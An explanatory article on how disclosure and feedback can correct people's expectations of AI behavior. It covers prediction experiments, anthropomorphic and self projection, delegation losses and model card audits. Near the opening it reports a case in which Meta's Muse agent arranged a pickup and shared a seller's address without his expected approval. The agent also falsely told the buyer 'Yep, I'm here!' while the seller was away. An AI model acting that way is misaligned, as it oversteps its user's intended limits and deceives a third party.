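# Correcting users' expectations of AI behavior through disclosure and feedback

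## What an accurate expectation of AI behavior is and how it is measured

People who use an AI system, or hand it a decision, act on an expectation of what it will do in a given situation. If the system does something else, the expectation was a misprediction. Developers and researchers have tried to reduce mispredictions through disclosure, which tells users about a system's behavior before or during use, and feedback, which shows them afterwards what the system did. Whether these efforts work depends on what counts as an accurate expectation, and studies differ considerably in what they measure.

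A small case from late September 2026 shows how an expectation can fail. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026) that within a day Muse had struck a deal and given a buyer Robb's address. When the buyer turned up, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was out. The agent had also accepted a low price, according to TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*.

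Robb had given Muse the address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected the agent to ask him again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Meta's review found no breach of privacy controls, so by the company's account the agent stayed within its permissions and Robb misjudged what the permission covered. Robb said Meta intends to make the prompt clearer, which would correct users' expectations through disclosure.

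### Mental models

Robb pictured the agent as needing separate approvals to answer a buyer's questions and to invite the buyer over. Psychologists call such a picture a mental model, an internal representation that a person uses to reason about a system and predict what it will do. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) explains that people build mental models from what they already know and from using the system. It gives an example of a harmful mistake, in which a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software which files to leave out. That programmer may unknowingly send secrets to an outside company.

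A mental model can be useful without describing how a system works inside. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that nobody needs to understand the refrigeration cycle to set a refrigerator's controls. Users need to be able to work out what would happen if the input changed. Researchers therefore distinguish a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural one, which also covers its inner workings.

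Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from interviews, think-aloud sessions, drawings, comprehension scales, or prediction tests. Sanchez and colleagues warn that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. A participant who describes a system fluently in an interview may still predict its behavior badly.

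### Predicting, judging, trusting and relying

Studies of how well people understand an AI often conflate four things: predicting what it will do, judging whether it will be right, trusting it, and relying on it. Suppose a bank clerk works with an AI system that recommends approving or rejecting loan applications. Prediction is saying what the system will recommend for the next applicant, and judging correctness is saying whether that recommendation will be a good one. Trust is the clerk's general confidence in the system, and reliance is whether the clerk accepts or overrides its recommendations.

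Suppose the clerk notices that the system rejects everyone who has changed jobs in the past year. The clerk can now predict its decisions better. But if the clerk mistakes the rule for sound lending practice, bad rejections will start to look justified, and the clerk will get worse at judging whether the system is correct. A different clerk might find the rule silly, lose trust, and begin overriding the system even on applications where it does better than people do, so that clerk's reliance would get worse even though their predictions had improved. A notice that the system is right 85% of the time could correct the clerk's judgment of its overall quality without helping the clerk predict how it will handle the next application.

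Experiments have found that people's ratings of AI advice can differ from its effect on their behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking with an AI chatbot, after talking with another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbots more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ across the conditions, so measuring only the ratings would have suggested a large advantage for AI advice that was absent from participants' behavior.

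In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant and planted a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions. Half the participants first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The second group did better on questions about the assistant's workings and found it easier to use, but they accepted more flawed suggestions per word and handed in letters with more errors. The size of the effect is uncertain. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and a pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who saw the longer video and 22% of those accepted by the others. The questions also tested knowledge of the mechanism rather than the ability to predict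 output. Still, the experiment suggests that people who understand an assistant better may not use it better.

Two measures are meant to show when trust and reliance are deserved. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence in an AI matches how often it is right. For example, when the clerk gives recommendations an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them should turn out correct. However, if the system is right 85% of the time, a clerk who says "85%" for every application is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which recommendations to check.

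Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output where the AI is the better choice and declining it elsewhere. People can fail at this by accepting too much or too little, so an overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of it. In the cover-letter experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of suggestions they accepted. Rismani and colleagues could detect the difference in oversight only because they knew which suggestions were bad. One of their exploratory measures, the share of accepted suggestions that contained errors, detects only overreliance. A writer who rejected nearly every good suggestion could still score well on it.

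### Correct answers and preferences

For many tasks, "right" has a plain meaning. In November 2026, an AI agent ordered 72 eggs for an investor whose shopping list had no eggs on it, as Landymore recounted in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (2026). Everyone can agree that this was an error. The low price for Robb's keyboard is harder to classify, because a seller who wanted to sell it by evening might have been delighted with that price.

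Many of the decisions that people delegate have no objectively correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, observe that economic decisions often have no answer that is correct for everyone, because they involve trade-offs such as more money against earlier money, efficiency against equity, or a higher expected reward against a safer one. Moral trade-offs work the same way. In such cases, accuracy is a property of the user's prediction, not of the AI's behavior. For example, a prediction that a model will give away £3 out of £10 can be right or wrong, even though there is no objectively correct amount to give.

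AI models have tendencies in such choices, but these differ between models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models with people in standard economic games. In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split a sum with another, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did. In the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, earns money for each, and loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. Opening *k* boxes pays *k* with probability (100 − *k*)/100, so the expected payoff peaks at 50 boxes, and opening fewer is a sign of caution. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened 50, while GPT and Llama were more cautious than people. Any single expectation about how "AI" handles risk would therefore have been wrong for some of these models, and newer versions may well choose differently.

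When a task has no correct answer, a study needs another standard for judging the AI's choice, such as the user's own choice. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people chose between lotteries, and AI agents tried to predict their choices. One agent used each person's written description of their preferences, and another used data on their earlier choices. Participants then guessed, for pay, how many choices each agent would predict correctly. Comparing the guess with the true count is a coarse check on calibration, because it can reveal overconfidence in the agent as a whole but not which choices the participant was wrong about.

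Another candidate is a social norm, but "expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand". *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants to rate how socially appropriate it would be for a language model to give a stranger each possible share of £10. These ratings measure what participants think the model ought to do. Someone can rate an even split as the most appropriate choice and still firmly predict that the model will keep all the money.

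A user deciding whether to delegate to an AI has to predict what it will do, and a wrong prediction can leave the user worse off. In a model by He and colleagues, the loss from delegating is the square of the distance between the AI's action and the action the user would have wanted. Suppose the distance is 4, so delegating brings a loss of 16, while deciding alone brings a loss of 10 from effort and remaining error. A user who knows this decides alone, but one who believes the distance is 2 expects a loss of only 4, delegates, and ends up 6 worse off than without the AI. The researchers' experiment tests whether people overestimate how close the AI's preferences are to human preferences or to their own.

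### How a prediction test works

In a prediction test, people predict what a system will do in cases they have not seen, and their answers are scored against what it does. Popowski and colleagues ran such a test with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant first studied a feed ranked by one algorithm, without being told how the algorithm ranked it. They then practiced by guessing which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. In the test, they judged new pairs without feedback.

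Participants' predictions were 85% accurate on average when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. Otherwise, they averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Technical complexity did not explain the difference. People could predict a ranking based on the language model GPT-4o's scores for writing quality, but they did only about ten percentage points better than guessing, at most, when posts were ranked by the share of commas in their punctuation.

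Testing people on new cases matters because they can remember old ones without having learned anything general. Paying for accuracy matters because participants otherwise lose nothing by guessing wrong, and may report what sounds sensible or what the AI ought to do. Popowski and colleagues paid ten cents for every correct answer beyond 15 out of 30. When participants predict an amount instead of choosing between two options, researchers measure how close the prediction is instead of counting correct answers. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so the experimenter needs a stable target. He and colleagues used GPT-4o's average choice, and paid a bonus to participants whose prediction came close enough to it.

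A high score alone does not show that a disclosure or lesson corrected people's expectations. Everyone in the ranking experiment did the practice round, so the 85% figure shows which algorithms people can learn to predict, but not how much the practice helped. To credit a disclosure or lesson with a gain, a study needs a group that makes the same predictions without it, or at least a score from before it. Before-and-after scores are weaker evidence because people get better at a test by taking it, and the second set of cases may be easier. Randomly assigning participants to a comparison group deals with both problems.

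People can also predict well for the wrong reasons. Participants whose stated mental model fully matched the algorithm were right 97.5% of the time, but 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a model that matched poorly or not at all. Some participants whose algorithm ranked posts only by likes believed it used views, replies or retweets, which tend to rise and fall with likes. Their predictions fail when these measures diverge, as with a post that has many views and few likes. A test of what people have learned has to include such cases.

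### The base-rate trap

On pairs of posts, someone who knows nothing about the system scores 50%. But many real systems produce one outcome much more often than the other, and a raw score can then be badly misleading. If the loan system approves 90 of every 100 applications, a clerk who always predicts "approve" scores 90% without having learned anything about which applications it rejects. A second clerk predicts 20 rejections, 8 of them correctly. This clerk knows more about the system but scores only 86%, from 78 correct approvals and 8 correct rejections.

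The trap can also make a disclosure look better than it is. If a system approves 90% of applications, a user who thinks it is strict and predicts rejection for a random 30% will be right 66% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Once told the approval rate, the user predicts approval every time and is right 90% of the time. The 24-point gain is real, and knowing the approval rate is useful, but the user still cannot identify any rejections in advance, and those are usually the cases in which a user would want to step in.

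Researchers can correct for this by scoring approvals and rejections separately and averaging the two rates. The clerk who always says "approve" then falls to 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, while the second clerk gets 83%. Researchers can also test people on equal numbers of each outcome, or report how much better people do than someone who always gives the most common answer. However, people who have practiced on equal numbers may come to expect far more rejections than the system produces in ordinary use.

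### The attempted corrections

Some corrections are documents. A model card is a short standard document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is the longer report that a developer publishes with a major model. Researchers audit the contents of both and study how people use them in the field. Users may instead get a brief statement of a system's accuracy and limits, or a behavior description, which states plainly how the system acts on a named type of case. Researchers test these messages in randomized trials, where some people get the message and others don't.

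Other corrections use individual cases. Example outputs show people how a system behaves, often during onboarding, when they practice on selected cases before using the system for real. Experiments compare different selections of cases, or compare teaching with no teaching. Explanations give reasons for an output, and simulatability studies test whether reading them helps people predict the model better. Outcome feedback shows people, after each prediction or decision, what the AI did or whether it was right, and repeated-use experiments follow them over many rounds. Debiasing training aims to reduce a systematic error of judgment directly. Psychologists developed this approach and tested it on human judgment in general.

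## Prediction experiments on how people misjudge AI choices

In a study by He and colleagues, people predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of economic problems without objectively correct answers. The researchers looked for two errors. Anthropomorphic projection means predicting that an AI will choose what people choose on average, and self projection means predicting that it will choose what the predictor would choose. Suppose people on average give a stranger 27 tokens out of 100, but one participant would keep everything. That participant will predict that the AI gives 27 tokens if they engage only in anthropomorphic projection, and none if they engage only in self projection.

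### How the experiment worked

In January 2025, the researchers recruited 300 US residents through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Participants first made nine choices of their own, for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Two asked how many tokens they would wager on a gamble. One asked how large a payment in 60 days they would want in place of 150 tokens in 30 days. Four were dictator games, including one where the recipient got two tokens for each token given and one where the recipient got half a token.

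The other two were games of strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 80 tokens if both cooperate and 70 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the cooperator earns 60. A player therefore earns 10 tokens more by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the beauty contest, everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

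Participants then predicted how an AI chatbot would answer the same nine problems and a tenth they had not seen, a dictator game with 200 tokens. They were shown the chatbot's exact instructions, which described it as a decision-making agent for a busy user and included nothing about that user's preferences. Participants knew that the chatbot had faced each problem many times, and they earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of its average answer.

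Participants did not know that the model they were predicting was GPT-4o, and they got no feedback on their predictions during the experiment. The researchers prompted the model to answer without reasoning first. They had registered their plan, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), before collecting data. It set out both hypotheses, the accuracy measure and the sample size, which left little room to pick an analysis that suited the results.

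### Predictions close to the average human choice

In all nine problems that participants had also faced, their average prediction was much closer to their own average choice than to GPT-4o's. The table shows seven of these problems. Its last column gives relative prediction accuracy, which He and colleagues used to compare the two distances.

| Problem | Participants' own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy |
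|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.204 |
| Tokens given away out of 100, recipient gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.105 |
| Tokens wagered out of 100, 35% chance to triple them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.154 |
| Tokens wagered out of 200, 50% chance of 2.5 times the wager | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.161 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days in place of 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.145 |
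| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.130 |
| Number chosen in the beauty contest | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.078 |

If *P* is the average prediction, *Y* the AI's average choice and *X* the participants' own average choice, relative prediction accuracy is

1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|).

The measure equals 1 when the prediction matches the AI's choice, 0 when it matches the human choice, and 0.5 when it is equally far from both. In the 100-token dictator game, the prediction was 17.2 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4.4 from the participants' own, so the measure is 1 − 17.2/21.6, or 0.20. That was the highest value in the experiment, and the lowest was 0.078 in the beauty contest. Every 95% confidence interval was below 0.5. Thirty-three participants had copied text from the page, perhaps to ask a chatbot for the answer, and excluding them lowered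 the measure in every problem.

The measure ignores direction, so it has to be read alongside the raw numbers. Participants wagered 32 tokens on the gamble with a 35% chance and predicted that the AI would wager slightly more, but GPT-4o wagered far less. Their prediction was further from GPT-4o's wager than their own wager was, yet it scored 0.154, about the same as predictions that moved slightly towards GPT-4o's choice. A very inaccurate prediction can also score well. Someone who predicted that GPT-4o would give away all 100 tokens would be off by 51 but score 0.59.

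A simple correction such as "the AI is cautious" would not have been enough, because GPT-4o was more cautious than participants in one gamble and bolder in the other. A wagered token returned 1.05 tokens on average in the gamble with a 35% chance of winning and 1.25 in the gamble with a 50% chance. Participants staked 32% of their tokens on the first gamble and 46% on the second, while GPT-4o staked 12% and 62%. A user would have needed to know how GPT-4o responds to the odds.

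He and colleagues suggest two possible causes of projection. People may believe that developers design AI models to behave like humans, or they may find the prediction hard and fall back on a convenient default. The experiment cannot separate these causes, which would call for different remedies. Better information should correct a default fairly easily, but people who believe that AI is designed to behave like humans might discount that information. People make a related error when they judge ability. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a language model to struggle with what humans find difficult, and Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan found that people generalize badly from a model's performance on one question to its performance on another.

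A follow-up in September 2025 suggests that people find an AI harder to predict than other people. He and colleagues had 300 new participants make the same choices and then predict the average choice of the other participants. In the 100-token dictator game, they predicted 23.9 tokens, and the true average was 20.1. Their error was about 4 tokens, compared with 17 when the earlier participants predicted GPT-4o's choice. The two groups differed somewhat in age and background, but the difference in error is large and appears in most of the problems.

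### Results for other models

The participants' accuracy depended on the model. The researchers put the same problems to three other models of the time. From 100 tokens, GPT-4o-mini gave away 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89, and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave away none. The participants' average prediction of 31.7 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same three models cooperated 93%, 0% and 50% of the time, so the prediction of 51% was nearly perfect for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These close matches were exceptions, and in 22 of the 27 comparisons with the three models, the average prediction was still closer to the human choice than to the AI's.

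Participants knew only that they were predicting the choices of "an AI chatbot", so some of their error came from not knowing which model it was. Naming the model probably wouldn't have helped most of them much, since few people know how a particular chatbot splits money with strangers.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its results should not be treated as estimates for the models people use now. Many newer models reason before they answer, which the researchers' prompt prevented, and some can draw on personal information about the user. He and colleagues say future models may well behave more as people expect, and they leave measuring the size of anthropomorphic projection for those models to later work. They think self projection is more likely to persist, because it concerns differences between users who are all predicting the same AI. Those differences can remain even if the AI's choices move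 closer to the human average.

### Predictions that follow one's own choice

To measure self projection, the researchers calculated the slope relating participants' predictions of the AI's choices to their own choices. A slope of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated, while a slope of 1 would mean that someone who gave ten tokens more than another participant also predicted that the AI would give ten more. The slopes ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in the dictator game with doubled gifts, with a median of about 0.4.

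In the plain 100-token dictator game, the slope was 0.35. According to the fitted line, a participant who kept everything predicted that the AI would give about 22 tokens, while one who gave away half predicted about 40. The correct answer for both was 48.9, so participants' own generosity was not evidence of what the AI would give. These slopes are probably too low, because careless choices are only a rough measure of people's preferences. When the researchers corrected for this noise in the gambles and dictator games, the slopes rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

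People seem to attribute their own generosity to the AI, rather than only repeating the numbers they had just chosen. Nobody had made the choice in the 200-token dictator game before predicting what the AI would do in it, yet participants who had been generous in the other dictator games still predicted a more generous AI. Their earlier gifts explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their wagers explained less than 4%. However, everyone in the experiment made choices of their own before predicting, which may have made them more aware of their own preferences. Someone who hands a decision to an AI to avoid thinking about it may project less.

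He and colleagues combine the two kinds of projection in one equation:

expected AI choice = average human choice + *r* × (AI's departure from that average) + *ρ* × (user's own departure from that average).

Relative prediction accuracy estimates *r*, the share of the AI's peculiarity that people anticipate, and the slope estimates *ρ*. A user with accurate expectations has *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0. In the experiment, *r* and *ρ* added up to between 0.28 and 0.60, and the confidence intervals excluded 1 in every problem. The sum would be 1 under a simpler theory in which people mix their own choice with the AI's true choice in some proportion. Anthropomorphic projection and self projection therefore appear to be separate errors.

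The distinction matters when trying to correct people's predictions. Suppose a message led every participant to raise their prediction in the dictator game by 17 tokens. The average prediction would then be right, but the predictions of someone who keeps everything and someone who gives half would still differ by about 17 tokens. Telling people what the AI actually gives could reduce both errors, provided they believe it and apply it to the decision at hand.

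In the follow-up experiment, people projected their own choices onto other people about as much as onto the AI. The slopes relating people's choices to their predictions were on average 0.87 times as steep for the AI as for humans. Psychologists and economists have long documented self projection. It distorts the average prediction less when people predict other people, because generous and selfish people err in opposite directions and the average comes out roughly right. Predictions for GPT-4o were also spread out, but around an average that was wrong.

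### Experience with AI

At the end of the experiment, participants reported how often they used generative AI, which models they had tried, and whether they paid for one. None of these measures was associated with clearly better predictions of GPT-4o's choices. Predictions in the baseline group missed by about 34 points on average on a scale of 0 to 100. The average miss was only 0.1 points smaller for heavy users and 2.9 points larger for paying subscribers, and the researchers could not distinguish either difference from zero.

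Self projection did not clearly decline with experience either. The slope was 0.06 lower for heavy users than for others, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 0.16. It was 0.08 higher among participants who had used a text chatbot such as ChatGPT than among those who had not. Participants who took longer than the median over a prediction projected about 0.06 less.

These results are weaker evidence against learning than they may seem. "Heavy user" meant someone who used generative AI on at least two days a week, which is a low bar. Participants also chose how much to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Most importantly, a person can use a chatbot every day to write emails without seeing how it divides money or what it does on average across many runs. The results suggest only that general familiarity with AI does not produce accurate expectations about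 a particular kind of choice.

Because participants predicted once, without feedback, the experiment cannot show whether they would learn from seeing the answers. It also cannot show whether a disclosure would have helped, since all 300 participants received the same information.

### Expecting a machine to be more rational or more fair

Some people expect an AI to behave differently from humans, which is a counterexample to anthropomorphic projection. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that participants in a beauty contest game picked zero more often against language models than against other people, and that those with high strategic ability were especially likely to do so. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects others to do the same, everyone picks zero, because any higher common guess would be above the winning target. Of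 the eleven participants who picked zero against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way to that answer, and four said they expected the models to cooperate so that all the winners could share the prize.

Eleven people is a small group, and their own moves are indirect evidence of what they predicted. The result is compatible with the averages in the table, where participants predicted that the AI would pick a number only two points lower than their own. A few strategically minded people may expect a highly rational machine, while most expect something close to a human player. Correcting most people's expectations by stressing how logical AI is could make the strategic few's error worse, given that GPT-4o picked 24 rather than zero.

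People can also hold an AI to a different standard than a person. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate splits were, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer among their peers, so that they would report what they thought was the shared norm. Half rated splits made by a person, and half rated splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the choice.

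Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate. But in eight of the eleven cases, participants rated the same split as less appropriate when a language model made it than when a person did. The gap was largest, at 0.21, when the recipient got £4, and was 0.20 for an even split. It disappeared for gifts of £8 or more. So people wanted the model to choose the same split as a person, but they were less comfortable with it making the choice.

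A second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a person. Surprisingly, the difference came from generous offers, which would have given the person deciding at least 60% of the money. Participants judged a language model's rejections of a person's offers much as they judged a human's rejections.

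The British participants thought that a language model ought to split the money evenly, but the Americans in the experiment by He and colleagues predicted that GPT-4o would give away less than a third. The samples and procedures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people who are paid for accuracy do not simply report what they think an AI ought to do. Here, doing so would have made their predictions more accurate, because GPT-4o gave away almost exactly half in all three of the ordinary dictator games.

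### Predicting whether an AI will succeed

People also mispredict AI behavior when success and failure are clear. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) used a video game in which a player has to land a spaceship between two flags. The 119 participants, all university students, first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of each of 40 recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human, and predicted whether each would succeed. They earned money for correct predictions and received no feedback. The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error, so it was very different from a chatbot.

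The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often. But people usually steadied the ship above the landing pad before coming down, while the AI tended to land outside the flags and slide across the ground to the middle. Students who knew which pilot they were watching correctly predicted the outcome of 70% of the human's successful landings and 66% of the failed ones, compared with 62% and 54% for the AI.

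Since 60% of the AI's landings succeeded, these figures mean that the students predicted 59% of them correctly. They could tell good landings from bad ones to some extent, but they would have scored slightly better by predicting success every time.

Half the students did not know whether an AI or a human was flying, and they found the AI's landings almost as hard to predict as the other students did. The difficulty therefore came from the AI's unfamiliar way of flying, and labeling the pilot as an AI did not remove it. This fits anthropomorphic projection, because someone who expects a human approach could easily mistake a long slide for a failure. However, the students predicted only the outcome, so Kandul and colleagues could not check what the students thought the AI would do next.

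The students also did not notice the difference. They thought they had predicted about as many of the AI's choices correctly as the human's. Students who had landed the ship more often were no better at predicting either pilot, but they were more confident: each additional 10 percentage points of successful landings was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the share of predictions they thought they had got right. Skill at a task may therefore be a poor basis for choosing who should supervise an AI doing it. People who do not notice that an AI is harder to predict also have little reason to look for help, such as a model card or a training session.

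### What mispredictions cost when people delegate

In the delegation model by He and colleagues, a user faces a decision without knowing the details, such as whether to donate to a charity that may not be effective. The user can follow a general rule without looking into the case, study the case, or delegate to an AI. Studying the case takes time and attention but leads to the best choice. Delegating takes no effort, but the user incurs the squared loss described earlier if the AI's choice differs from their own.

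Suppose the variance of the decision problems is 1, so acting on the general rule brings an average loss of 1. Suppose also that the effort of studying the case is equivalent to a loss of more than 1 for the user, who perceives half of the AI's bias (the distance between its choice and the right one). The table shows what happens as the AI improves.

| AI's actual bias | Loss the user expects from delegating | What the user does | Actual loss |
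|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.05² = 1.10 | Acts on the general rule | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.95² = 0.90 | Delegates | 1.9² = 3.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.45² = 0.20 | Delegates | 0.9² = 0.81 |

When the bias falls from 2.1 to 1.9, the AI becomes better aligned with the user, but the user's loss more than triples. This is because the improvement is just large enough that the user starts delegating, even though delegating is still a bad idea. The user gains from having the AI only when the bias drops below 1. A user who perceived the bias correctly would lose 1 in the first two cases and 0.81 in the third, so correcting the expectation would remove the harm without any change to the AI.

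In the experiment, people anticipated much less than half of GPT-4o's bias. If the user in the model perceived only 20% of it, roughly the figure for the 100-token dictator game, they would start to delegate as soon as the bias fell below 5, and would lose almost 25. The exact size of such losses depends on the assumption that they grow with the square of the mismatch. In many everyday decisions, a large mismatch may matter less than this assumption implies.

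Self projection has a different effect in the model. Suppose now that the AI always makes the ideal choice for the average user, but each user expects its choice to be shifted from that average by 40% of their own difference. Someone whose preferences differ from the average by 1.6 would lose 2.56 by delegating, but expects to lose only (0.6 × 1.6)², or 0.92. They delegate because following the general rule would lose them 1. Someone who differs by 1.7 expects to lose 1.04 by delegating, so they follow the general rule and end up better off than the first user, despite having more unusual preferences. The people most at risk are those with moderately unusual preferences, who would do worse by delegating but still expect it to work better than the general rule.

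These results describe an idealized user, since the participants predicted the AI's choices but never had the chance to delegate any. There is separate evidence that expectations affect delegation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were more likely to hand a decision to it. But that study concerned beliefs about accuracy, and people may respond differently to the belief that an AI shares their preferences.

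## Audits and field studies of model cards and other published documents

People who want to base their predictions of a model's behavior on more than general familiarity with AI can read what its developer publishes about it. The best-known format is the model card, which researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed in 2018. Researchers later audited thousands of these cards and watched non-experts try to understand one.

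### What a model card contains

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages, divided into nine sections, to discourage people from using models in unsuitable settings. At the time, people often discovered systematic errors only after a model was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later helped show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. The paper includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photos.

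| Section | What it covers | Example from the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version and type of model | A neural network, version 1, from 2018 |
| Intended use | Uses the developers had in mind, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, but not detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Age and gender |
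| Metrics | Measures of performance, and the reasons for choosing them | Four kinds of error rate |
| Evaluation data | Data for testing the model | Photos of celebrities |
| Training data | Data the model learned from | Other photos from the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates for older men, younger women and so on |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and attempts to reduce them | The photos show public figures |
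| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice for users | No results by race or skin type |

The breakdown by group was central to the proposal because an average can hide large differences. When the detector labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of smiles among men in general.

A second sample card covered a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. The classifier's first version did poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while its fifth version performed much more evenly across groups. Someone who had learned what to expect from the first version would have been wrong about the fifth. Mitchell and colleagues recommended a new card with every release.

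"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and says that any standard is unlikely to be strict enough soon to prevent misleading cards. It suggests combining cards with other checks, such as outside audits, and leaves how readers interpret cards to future research.

### Error rates and particular cases

Suppose a family uses the smile detector to sort photos. After reading the card, they know to double-check the "smiling" labels on pictures of their grandfather. That corrects their expectations about this type of photo, but it doesn't help them work out which pictures of him are mislabeled.

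Even an error rate reported for a specific type of case may not apply in a new setting. Suppose a smile detector correctly labels 90% of smiling faces and wrongly labels 10% of other faces as smiling. In an album where half of the faces are smiling, 10% of its "smiling" labels will be wrong. Among 100 passport photos with only ten smiles, it will correctly label nine of the ten and wrongly label nine of the other 90, so half of its "smiling" labels will be wrong. A user who expected the album's error rate to hold for the passport photos would trust those labels far too much.

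The model card format works less well for decisions that have no correct answer, because there is no error rate for how much money a model gives to a stranger. Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to adapt the sections, so a card could report a model's typical choices instead. For GPT-4o, one line could describe its gifts in the ordinary dictator games, but not its wagers, which varied with the odds. Users would also have to judge which of the tested choices resembles their own decision.

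### What developers write in practice

Most developers leave out much of what the proposal asked for. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. About 43% of the models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the 32,111 cards for keywords to identify which sections developers had filled in.

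| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model, which helps others build on it. They were much less likely to describe how well it worked or where it failed, which users need to know to form accurate expectations. Popular models had better cards, but more than half of the top 100 lacked an evaluation section.

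Some sections were also present but contained little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, discussed test results. Those results usually covered a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a note that the model was not intended for production. Users who read such a disclaimer have a reason to be careful but don't learn what is likely to go wrong.

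Over time, developers filled in the training section of model cards more often and the limitations and evaluation sections less often. The environmental section also became more common, and tools automatically wrote about 85% of these sections while building the model. Developers might report test results more often if their software also filled in the evaluation section automatically.

The audit used a keyword search, which doesn't check whether a section is accurate and can miss a warning placed somewhere else. The data also predate the release of ChatGPT, and most people who use chatbots have no reason to visit Hugging Face.

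### An experiment on downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect how much people use a model. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, each with no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card.

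Downloads can change for many reasons, such as a holiday or a surge of interest in AI. The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with new cards:

effect = (new cards, after − before) − (no new cards, after − before).

If downloads rose by 10% for models with new cards and by 4% for the others, the estimated effect would be 6 percentage points. This assumes that downloads would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the new cards.

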